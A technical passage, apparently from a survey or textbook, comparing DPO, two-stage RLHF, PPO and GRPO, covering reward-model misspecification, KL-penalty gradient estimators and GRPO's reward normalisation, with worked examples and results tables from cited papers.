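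These results support the usual defence of the Bradley–Terry model, that it is a good approximation when people broadly agree about quality. But average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model works when they don't. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which some annotators judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

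| Training data | Accuracy on helpfulness | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

Training one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by only four points, but the model scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, differences between responses explained 63% of the variation in scores with helpfulness data, 53% with harmlessness data and 41% with both. The lower figure for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two standards without anyone labelling it. Ranking responses by the bottom of their range instead of the average reduced the share of jailbreaks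 where that version ranked the harmful answer higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

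## Do DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same model?

DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same model if the policy can be any distribution over responses. DPO's derivation needs this assumption because it replaces the reward with a formula that holds only at the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective. A neural network with a limited number of parameters can't represent every distribution or every reward function. If the policy can't represent the optimal distribution, or the reward model can't represent the true reward, the two methods can produce different models even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

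The difference may be modest in practice. According to Raheja and Pochhi, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO, compared with 8% from better preference data. But the theory helps explain why published comparisons disagree about which method is better.

### Which method wins when a model class falls short

Shi, Song and colleagues compare DPO with two-stage RLHF in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited data, exact optimisation and Bradley–Terry preferences, and score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. How the two methods compare depends on whether the class of reward models contains the true reward and whether the class of policies contains the best policy.

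| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO finds it, RLHF may not |
| Policy class does not | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win |

One example, adapted from their proofs, covers the two cases in which only one class falls short. Responses y₁ and y₂ have a reward of 1, y₃ has a reward of 0, and the reference model produces all three equally often. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore avoid y₃ only by almost never producing one of the two good responses.

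People like y₁ and y₂ equally, so DPO's loss is lowest at θ = 0 for any β. The trained model is then identical to the reference model and writes the bad response, y₃, a third of the time. RLHF learns the true reward and, at β = 0.1, moves θ to about 10 or −10. It writes one good response almost every time and y₃ about once in 22,000 attempts. It scores 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO. An unrestricted policy would write both good responses and score 0.96, but RLHF loses that variety here in order to avoid y₃.

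Now suppose the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model has to give y₃ the average of the scores for y₁ and y₂. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference model unchanged. DPO finds the true optimum, which produces y₃ about once in 44,000 samples.

If the policy and reward classes are both too limited but can express the same rewards, the two methods still match, as in the equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues. Online DPO can do better than both, because it fits the rewards of responses that the current policy generates. If the classes differ, either method can produce the better policy, sometimes by luck, and a better fit to the comparisons doesn't guarantee a better policy. In one constructed example, the policy is the limited one above and the reward model can express only the scores 0.1, −0.1 and 0. These scores fit people's choices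 slightly worse than DPO's implicit reward does, since y₁ and y₂ are equally good. But the false preference for y₁ moves the policy away from y₃, and RLHF scores 0.73 against DPO's 0.67.

Fresh comparisons do not necessarily help a limited policy. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF can still beat online DPO even when online DPO uses PILAF, a method of sampling pairs that makes the DPO loss approximate the RLHF objective. The approximation gets worse as rewards get larger, and in their experiments RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew when they multiplied the rewards.

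It is unclear which case applies to language models. Shi and colleagues, like Swamy and colleagues, argue that a policy has to learn a harder function than a reward model does, so it is more likely to fall short when the two are the same size. That would favour RLHF. But reward models are often smaller than policies. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. Probably the reward class does not contain the true reward and the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, and in that case the theory does not predict that either method is better in general.

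To test the four cases, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on a safety dataset and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited. Online DPO did better when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was. These results match the table, but in the first test RLHF used the true reward instead of learning it from comparisons.

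The paper also sorts earlier studies into the four cases. For example, it attributes DPO's win over PPO in an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues to a weak reward model. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the result was known. Since either method can win when both classes fall short, any result would fit at least one of the four cases.

### How many comparisons each method needs

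With limited data, the complexity of each class matters even if it contains the truth. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features, and policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of d_P features, up to normalisation. With n comparisons, the errors from limited data are of order

√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

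The KL penalty also makes both methods lose some reward, and this loss grows with β. For DPO, a smaller β reduces this loss but increases the error from limited data. The best β is of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of the same order. The difference between the methods then depends on the number of features. If the policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same error as two-stage RLHF, ignoring constants. The theorem for DPO also requires policy features that can express every reward in the reward class, so d_P is normally at least as large as d_R.

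If the reward class does not contain the true reward, more data cannot remove all of RLHF's error. Nika and colleagues bound the remaining error by twice the largest gap between the true reward and its best approximation in that class. DPO can avoid this error if its policy class contains the optimal policy and β shrinks as data accumulate. This agrees with the top right cell of the table above, although Nika and colleagues measure reward without subtracting the penalty.

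Shi and colleagues find that RLHF can need less data even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features, d. In their example, a response has two tokens. The reward for the first depends on only k of the d features, and the reward for the second has a simple form that the learner already knows. The table shows the order of the mean squared error in the estimated reward gaps between compared responses.

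| Estimate | Error |
|---|---|
| DPO, best possible method | at least d/n |
| Reward model restricted to k features | k log d / n |
| Reward model with a penalty on large weights | √(k log d / n) |

DPO can't benefit from the reward's simplicity because the right probability for the first token also depends on an average over everything the reference model might write next. That average can involve all d features, even if the reward involves only a few.

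The advantage may be small at realistic levels of sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that an effective reward model needs 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features and k = 50, k log d is about 345, so the reward model's error would be about a third of DPO's, again ignoring constants. The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d². With that much data, the guarantee for the penalised reward model is weaker than DPO's upper bound of order d/n. The proven separation therefore depends on restricting the reward model to k features, which is hard to compute and isn't part of ordinary reward modelling. The theorem also doesn't directly cover responses of three or more tokens.

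Ordinary reward models nevertheless seem to need less data than DPO. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either general quality or safety. The reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, particularly with fewer comparisons. This reward model did not search for a small set of features, so the experiment supports the claim that reward models need less data better than it supports the claim that such a search is the reason.

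Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) find, like Swamy and colleagues, that implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones trained on the same data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, they attribute this to the implicit models' heavier reliance on superficial token-level cues, a cause that doesn't require a sparse reward. For instance, an implicit model could score a good answer poorly because its wording is unusual. The difference between the models would remain even if both could represent the true reward.

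### DPO as a projection

When no available policy fits everyone's choices, DPO has to compromise. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that the compromise depends on how often people compared each pair. With unlimited data, DPO finds the policy π that minimises

Σ n(y,y′) KL( p(y ≻ y′) ‖ p_π(y ≻ y′) ).

Here n(y,y′) is the relative frequency of each comparison, p is the true preference rate, and p_π is the rate that the policy's implicit reward predicts. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express. If the true reward belongs to that set, the frequencies don't affect the result. Otherwise, DPO fits the most common comparisons best, which makes its fit to the others worse.

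Their example uses the one-parameter policy above, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and starts from a uniform reference model. The rewards are now 1 for y₁, 2 for y₂ and 0 for y₃. Compared with y₃, the policy's implicit reward is βθ higher for y₁ and βθ lower for y₂, so the policy can't rank both y₁ and y₂ above y₃.

If almost all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, DPO fits their reward gap of 1 by setting βθ = 1. At β = 10, θ is 0.1, and the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The best response, y₂, is now the least likely, and expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968. The data are unlimited and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so neither noise nor a shortage of data causes the failure.

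The next table extends the example to other mixtures of comparisons, with β still at 10.

| Comparisons | θ | Probability of y₂ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 33.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, almost all y₁ against y₃ | 0.100 | 30.1% | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| DPO, almost all y₁ against y₂ | −0.050 | 35.0% | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| DPO, almost all y₂ against y₃ | −0.200 | 40.2% | 1.073 | 0.941 |
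| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.043 | 34.8% | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 35.1% | 1.018 | 1.009 |

Comparing mostly y₂ with y₃ gives the highest expected reward, but the policy moves so far that the penalty outweighs the gain. When all three kinds of comparison are equally common, DPO does almost as well as RLHF. DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of y₁ with y₃ are more than 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds.

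That imbalance would not arise if the reference model supplied both responses in each pair, because a uniform model makes all three comparisons equally common. The failure can arise only if the comparisons come from another source, such as a public dataset of responses from different models. Developers often train on such datasets, so the problem is realistic, but the example doesn't show how often it occurs.

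Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO fails here even though the reference model covers every response well, so Song and colleagues' global coverage condition doesn't guarantee success. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, because their bound also depends on the error in the learned reward, which the limited policy can't remove.

RLHF's advantage in the example also depends on learning the true reward first. That requires enough data on the rarer pairs, because a reward model trained on very few comparisons involving y₂ will estimate y₂'s reward poorly. The reward model must also be more flexible than the policy, because one with the same restriction would make the same compromise as DPO.

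One way to address this is to choose the comparisons deliberately. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) optimises how often each pair of candidate responses to a prompt is compared, before collecting labels for DPO.

### Giving DPO more freedom

Gopalan and colleagues propose changing the loss instead. Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable score, which is used in predicting people's choices but is not part of the policy. A penalty discourages extra scores that would change which policy RLHF should find.

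In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of y₁ and y₂ has almost no effect on RLHF's best θ when β is large, because changing θ raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. AuxDPO can therefore split the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The policy can express the first part by setting θ to −0.05, and the additional scores supply the second. All the predicted choices are now correct, so the frequencies no longer matter. RLHF's exact answer is −0.053, which differs slightly because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that holds near the reference model.

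The experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. DPOP is a variant of DPO designed to keep preferred responses likely.

| Training data | Starting model | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

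AuxDPO also distinguished preferred from rejected responses more accurately than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The largest gaps came when the test data differed from the training data. With Qwen3 0.6B trained on UltraFeedback, for example, DPO reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO increased it by 18%.

These are large gains, but their cause is uncertain. The experiments don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO achieved its stated purpose of moving the model closer to the RLHF solution. The algorithm also differs from the theory, which gives an additional score to every possible response and so has far more scores than the model has parameters. The algorithm adds scores only for responses in the dataset, usually far fewer than the number of parameters. Enforcing the constraint exactly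 on those responses would normally force every additional score to zero and turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The results therefore depend on enforcing it loosely, and the additional scores may help partly by absorbing labels that the policy would otherwise overfit.

### Does the reference model already have to prefer the right response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a different objection, which doesn't depend on a limited policy. They claim that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the RLHF optimum gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Write δ for log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ), which is positive when the policy favours the preferred response. At the RLHF optimum,

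δ = δ_ref + ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )/β,

so the condition fails whenever the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough to outweigh the reward gap.

To test this claim, suppose δ_ref is −3, the reward gap is 1 and β is 1. The reference model writes the worse response about 20 times as often as the better one, and the RLHF optimum is δ = −3 + 1 = −2. People choose the better response 73% of the time, so DPO's loss is lowest when σ(δ + 3) = 0.73, which also gives δ = −2. The two methods agree exactly even though the condition fails, and both resulting models still write the worse response about 7.4 times as often as the better one.

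*RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF find the same policy if policies are unrestricted and the reward model's loss has a minimum. The result holds regardless of which response the reference model favours.

Yang and colleagues' proof is wrong because it leaves out the labels that favour the worse response. They start from the RLHF optimum, raise δ slightly and conclude that DPO's loss falls. The loss does fall on labels that favour the better response. In the example, raising δ from −2 to −1.8 lowers it on those labels from 0.313 to 0.263. But the loss on the other 27% of labels rises from 1.313 to 1.463, and the average rises from 0.582 to 0.586. The proof also never uses the assumption that the theorem's condition fails. If it were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF always differ, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

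Yang and colleagues identify a real limitation of DPO, but RLHF shares it. Matching the RLHF optimum doesn't guarantee that the model will favour the response people prefer. If the reference model is strongly biased towards bad responses, the trained model can keep much of that bias under either method, unless β is small or the reward gap is large.

They estimate that their condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. However, δ_ref compares the probabilities of whole responses, which tend to be lower for longer responses regardless of quality. Its standard deviation in their data is about 47 nats, while the reward gap divided by β averages only 0.2, so the measurement mostly tests which response has the higher total probability.

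The average also implies a reward gap of 0.02. With that gap, people would choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale that the condition requires. A gap of 1 would be more typical of human preferences. If δ_ref follows a bell curve, that gap would reduce the failure rate to about 37%, which is still a large share of the data.

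### Finite data and incomplete training

Limited data alone does not make the two methods produce different models when the policy and the reward model are unrestricted. If eight out of ten labels favour the better response in the example above, the best-fitting reward gap is log 4, or 1.39, and both methods give δ = −1.61. With only one label, neither loss has a minimum, and the gap keeps widening under both methods.

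Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the outcome depends on when training stops and how the model generalises from other pairs. The two methods can therefore easily differ. A reward model that stops training at a gap of 0.5 gives an RLHF optimum of −2.5, even if further training would have lowered its loss. DPO has no separate reward model, so its final policy is whatever the last update produces. Even if the gap grows, the preferred response may not become more likely, because both responses' probabilities can fall.

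Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can also get stuck before it favours the better response, because its updates weaken as δ rises. How much they weaken depends on β and the starting δ. When the label favours the better response, the weight on each update starts at 0.5. At β = 0.1, a pair that starts at δ = −3 still has a weight of 0.43 when δ reaches zero, so progress hardly slows. For a pair that starts at δ = −47, the weight has fallen to 0.009 by then, so DPO could well stall on such pairs during a short training run.

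To prevent this, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO). CPO adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, which leads to a DPO-style loss with a larger target margin. To test it, they deliberately damaged reference models by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then trained on the rest of the data and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

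| Share of data used to damage the reference model | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO's lead was much smaller with the original reference model, at 26.6% against 25.1% for DPO, although a different GPT-4 model judged those responses. During training with the damaged models, DPO left more pairs than CPO did in which the preferred response had gained ground on the rejected one but was still less likely. Yang and colleagues interpret this as DPO getting stuck. But when their condition fails, the RLHF optimum usually leaves pairs in that same state, as in the example with δ = −2. CPO avoids this because it optimizes a different objective. Without an RLHF run from the same damaged models, we can't tell from this experiment whether DPO stalled or reached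 the RLHF solution.

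## Do the training algorithms optimise the objective in the theory?

An RLHF run, too, can miss the policy that the theories describe, which exactly maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Developers take a limited number of noisy steps towards that policy, and their code often follows the gradient of a different objective because of how it computes the penalty or rescales the rewards.

### How PPO and GRPO update a policy

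Both algorithms build on the policy gradient, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as a product of two factors:

change in parameters ∝ A(y) ∇log π(y).

The gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make response y more likely. The advantage A(y) is how much better y scored than the policy's average response. The update uses the product A(y)∇log π(y), so it makes responses that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. Averaged over all the responses the current policy might generate, this product is the gradient of expected reward. A real update estimates that average from a small sample.

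PPO estimates the average score with a value model, another large network that trains alongside the policy. It also takes several steps on each batch of responses, so the policy moves away from π_old, the version that wrote them. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's probability under π to its probability under π_old. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where the clip function moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once it is 20% likelier than it was under π_old, and a token with a negative advantage stops mattering once it is 20% less likely. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps its gradient, so later steps can correct the mistake.

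GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, keeps the clipping but drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and sets

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards ).

If every response in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes nothing to the update even if all its answers are wrong.

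### Staying close to the reference and to the last update

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the fixed reference model, while clipping keeps it close to π_old, which changes with every batch. The penalty is part of the objective, so it helps determine which policy is optimal. Clipping affects only how training gets there, because once the policy stops changing, π equals π_old, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

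He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restraints increasingly conflict. A policy has to stay close to both models, and as π_old moves away from π_ref, fewer policies satisfy both conditions. They replace the restraints with a single weighted penalty,

β [ α KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_old) ],

and prove that the best policy for one round of training is proportional to π_ref^α π_old^(1−α) e^(A/β). In effect, each round uses a reference model partway between the original and the latest policy.

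If this formula is applied repeatedly, every round reaches its optimum and the advantages are not rescaled, the policy converges to π_ref e^(r/(αβ)), up to normalisation. This is the ordinary RLHF optimum with a penalty weight of αβ, so at α = 0.1 the effective weight is a tenth of β. No policy can earn more average reward than this optimum at the same KL divergence from the reference model, so the new penalty cannot produce better policies that the old objective ruled out. Any gain must come from a weaker overall penalty or from better optimisation.

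In experiments by He and colleagues, adding the second penalty to PPO while keeping clipping raised its win rate over the starting model on a helpfulness task from 80.9% to 90.4%. They also turned the formula into an algorithm called DAR, which trains the policy to imitate its own samples, with more weight on better ones. Averaged over three tasks, DAR beat the starting model 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of its lead over GRPO came from summarisation (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were almost level on harmlessness.

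He and colleagues also report that DAR gets more reward for a given amount of KL regularisation. But for DAR they measure KL with the weighted formula, which counts most of the distance from the latest policy and only a fraction α of the distance from the original policy. A like-for-like comparison would measure every method's distance from the original policy. When they set α to zero, the policy wrote unnecessarily long responses, and 8% of them did not end properly.

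### How code for the KL penalty changes the objective

The three usual per-sample estimates of the KL divergence, k1, k2 and k3, come from a blog post by John Schulman, who presented them as ways of measuring the divergence. Developers then began to use them as loss terms. Training on such a loss uses the gradient of the estimate, which can be a poor estimate of the divergence's gradient even when the estimate of the divergence itself is good.

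The reason is that a change in the policy affects KL(π‖π_ref) by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy writes that response. Differentiating an estimate of the KL on a fixed batch of samples captures only the first effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the gradient that remains in each case. The averages below are over responses from the current policy.

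- **k1 = log(π/π_ref).** Its gradient is ∇log π. The average is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one.
- **k2 = ½ (log(π/π_ref))².** Its gradient is log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, and the average is the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), as intended.
- **k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref).** Its gradient is (1 − π_ref/π) ∇log π. The average is −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL.

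k1 and k3 estimate the KL divergence correctly on average, while k2 is biased. However, only k2 gives the right gradient when used as a loss term.

Suppose the policy in the three-response example has reached the RLHF optimum at β = 1. The table gives the factor that multiplies ∇log π for each response. A positive factor pushes the response's probability down, and a negative one pushes it up.

| Loss term | A | B | C |
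|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k2 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| k3 | −1.79 | −0.03 | 0.62 |

With k1, the pushes cancel out, so the reference model has no effect. With k2, they balance the rewards, so the policy does not change. With k3, the policy moves to the forward-KL optimum, where A, B and C have probabilities of 21%, 22% and 57% instead of 18%, 29% and 53%. Tang and Munos confirmed in a simulation with 100 possible responses that training with k3 converges to the forward-KL optimum.

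The difference between k2 and k3 grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. For a response that is 1,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model, the factor is 6.9 with k2 but just under 1 with k3. For a response that is 1,000 times less likely, it is −6.9 with k2 and −999 with k3. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3 penalises responses the policy overuses too weakly, and can cause very large updates when the policy samples a response it has made much less likely.

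PPO-based RLHF, as in InstructGPT, avoids the problem by subtracting βk1 from the reward. The code treats k1 as a constant, and the policy gradient accounts for how often each response occurs. Liu and colleagues prove that this gives the same average gradient as using k2 as a loss when each response counts as a single choice. GRPO uses k3 as a loss, so its usual implementation belongs with the forward-KL objectives among the f-divergences, although its designers meant to estimate the reverse KL.

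Implementations apply the loss to each token separately, which adds another error. An early token affects which later tokens the policy generates, and so how far those depart from the reference model, but a token-by-token loss ignores this effect. Even with k2, it gives only part of the gradient for the whole response. Putting k1 in the reward and crediting each token with the penalties that follow it gives the full gradient.

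Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, measured the consequences by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Where the estimate goes | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 as a loss | zero | unstable in some runs |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 as a loss | forward KL for each token | stable |

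For Qwen at β = 0.05, relative accuracy was 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on university science questions with k1 in the reward than with k3 as a loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. However, the same β restrains the policy by different amounts under the two methods, and accuracy rose under both as β fell. The results therefore don't separate the effect of the KL's direction from the effect of its strength.

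Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With k1 as a loss, training was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty, as expected given the zero gradient. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference model than with k3, and its rewards varied less.

Several papers propose fixes. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) restores the missing effect by multiplying k3 by a factor that equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports k3's value but uses k2's gradient. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise in the gradient without adding bias. All the gradients above also assume that the current policy generated the responses. If an older policy generated them, each term needs an additional weight. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM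 Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to find the correct weight for each version of the penalty.

### What GRPO's normalisation does to the target

GRPO would not optimise the RLHF objective even if its penalty were corrected, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also changes the reward term. In a group of two, each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the rewards, and the standard deviation is also half that gap, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 1 or by 100. Two nearly equal responses, whose order may depend on noise in the reward model, get the same advantages as an excellent response and a useless one.

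Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find the policies at which GRPO stops changing. They assume unrestricted policies and leave out the clipping, which has no effect at such a point. Let G(y) be the expected advantage of response y in a group whose other members come from the policy itself. Any response that the final policy still writes satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − ( G(y) − average G )/β ).

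The RLHF optimum multiplies π_ref by an exponential function of reward. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as logarithmic pooling, a standard way of merging two opinions by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. GRPO pools the reference model and the reward differently. Its k3 penalty replaces the exponential with a reciprocal, and its normalisation replaces the reward with a group-relative score.

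For groups of two, G(y) is the probability that y beats another response from the policy minus the probability that it loses. Apart from the penalty, this is the objective of Nash learning with the reward model as the judge. In the three-response example at β = 1, GRPO produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.29, 0.26 and 0.45, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 under RLHF. Raising C's reward from 2 to 100 would make RLHF produce C almost every time but would leave GRPO's policy unchanged. At β = 0.04, a default in the TRL library, GRPO still produces the vague response A 2% of the time, while RLHF would almost never produce it.

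With large groups, GRPO instead divides the reward gap by the standard deviation of the policy's own rewards, σ, which is equivalent to replacing β with βσ. As the policy settles on one answer, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model is right 1% of the time. At β = 1, RLHF raises that to 2.7%, GRPO with groups of two to 10%, and GRPO with very large groups to 51%. If the right answer's reward were only 0.1, RLHF would reach 1.1%, but both GRPO figures would be unchanged.

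At β = 0.04, GRPO with large groups ends up answering correctly at least 99.8% of the time, even if the reference model was only rarely correct. In practice, though, a policy can't learn from a correct answer that never appears in its samples.

Vojnovic and Yun show that two changes bring GRPO back to an RLHF-style objective. Weighting the k3 penalty by π/π_old restores the reverse KL, and subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation restores the reward. Each response's own reward is still part of the mean, which scales the reward term by 1 − 1/n for groups of n. Groups of two therefore behave as if β were twice as large.

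### Training with β at zero, or stopping early

Lambert notes that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still penalise KL from a reference model. Training on problems with checkable answers often omits the penalty. Liu and colleagues cite DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that removed the penalty to improve performance. *AGPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of GRPO, tried three values of the penalty's weight, β, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on the MATH test was 77.2% at β = 0, 76.8% at 0.0005 and 76.3% at 0.001, and zero was also best or joint best on the other tests. However, performance without the penalty declined noticeably over hundreds of training steps.

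At β = 0, the objective no longer determines a single policy. If a program marks answers right or wrong, every policy that is always right gets the same score, whether it can produce one proof or a thousand. The reward-tilted formula is undefined because it divides by β, and the Bayesian posterior is undefined too. Song and colleagues' guarantee for RLHF no longer applies, since it requires good coverage up to a KL divergence proportional to 1/β. The policy that training produces therefore depends on where training starts, which path it takes and when it stops.

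In an idealised case, stopping early has the same effect as the missing KL penalty towards π_ref. Setting α to zero in He and colleagues' formula gives a method that maximises reward in each round with a KL penalty of weight η towards the latest policy only. After T exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref e^(Tr/η). This is the RLHF optimum with β = η/T, so halving the number of rounds doubles β. With GRPO's normalisation and large groups, the result is still a reward-tilted distribution for each prompt, but σ differs between prompts, so β does too, without anyone having chosen its values. With groups of two, the exponent adds up win rates instead of rewards.

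Ordinary gradient steps don't follow this path. Suppose the reference model writes one right answer 30% of the time, another right answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. The reward-tilted distribution keeps the right answers at 3 to 1 for every β, so when the wrong answer is down to 1%, their probabilities are 74% and 25%. If a policy with one adjustable score per answer instead follows the exact gradient of expected reward, each right answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the ratio between them grows. By the time the wrong answer is down to 1%, their probabilities are 95% and 4%. Both policies are 99% accurate, but the second is 1.02 nats from the reference model instead of 0.86. Early stopping limits how far the policy moves, but doesn't ensure that it moves as the theory describes.

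Some of the theoretical results still hold. If β is positive, the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt) still shows how far a run falls short of the optimum. The theory of f-divergences still covers code that uses k3 on whole responses, with the forward KL in place of the reverse. However, the equivalence of DPO and two-stage RLHF does not apply to a run that stops early.

### Are small updates close enough?

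Defenders of the theory can reply that these differences hardly matter while the policy stays near the reference model, and the algebra supports this. For a token 10% more likely than under the reference model, the factor is 0.095 for k2 and 0.091 for k3. GRPO applies the penalty to each token, so even a total divergence of 10 nats may be a small change at each step if it is spread over 500 tokens.

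Tang and Munos tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, once with the correct gradient for each token and once with k3. The two runs achieved about the same reward at each level of KL divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the policy started far from its reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while k3 made little progress. A gradient that also accounted for each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster. The reply therefore holds for short runs that keep the policy close to its reference, but not for large changes in behaviour.

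Another test is to derive an algorithm from the KL-regularised objective and compare it with PPO. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) does this for summarisation and dialogue. Its method is equivalent, in a specific sense, to a version of PPO, and optimised the objective about equally well. PPO's improvised treatment of the penalty therefore seems to do little harm. But matching another algorithm doesn't show that either is near the optimum, which PPO approached only slowly in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment. A language-model judge also consistently preferred the new method's responses to PPO's, so two policies with similar scores on the objective can still differ in quality.

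*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient of the RLHF objective nearly vanishes when the policy's responses to a prompt all get similar rewards. On such a prompt, a short training run leaves the policy near the reference model, even if the optimum is far away. GRPO's normalisation counters this by enlarging small reward differences, but it also enlarges noise.

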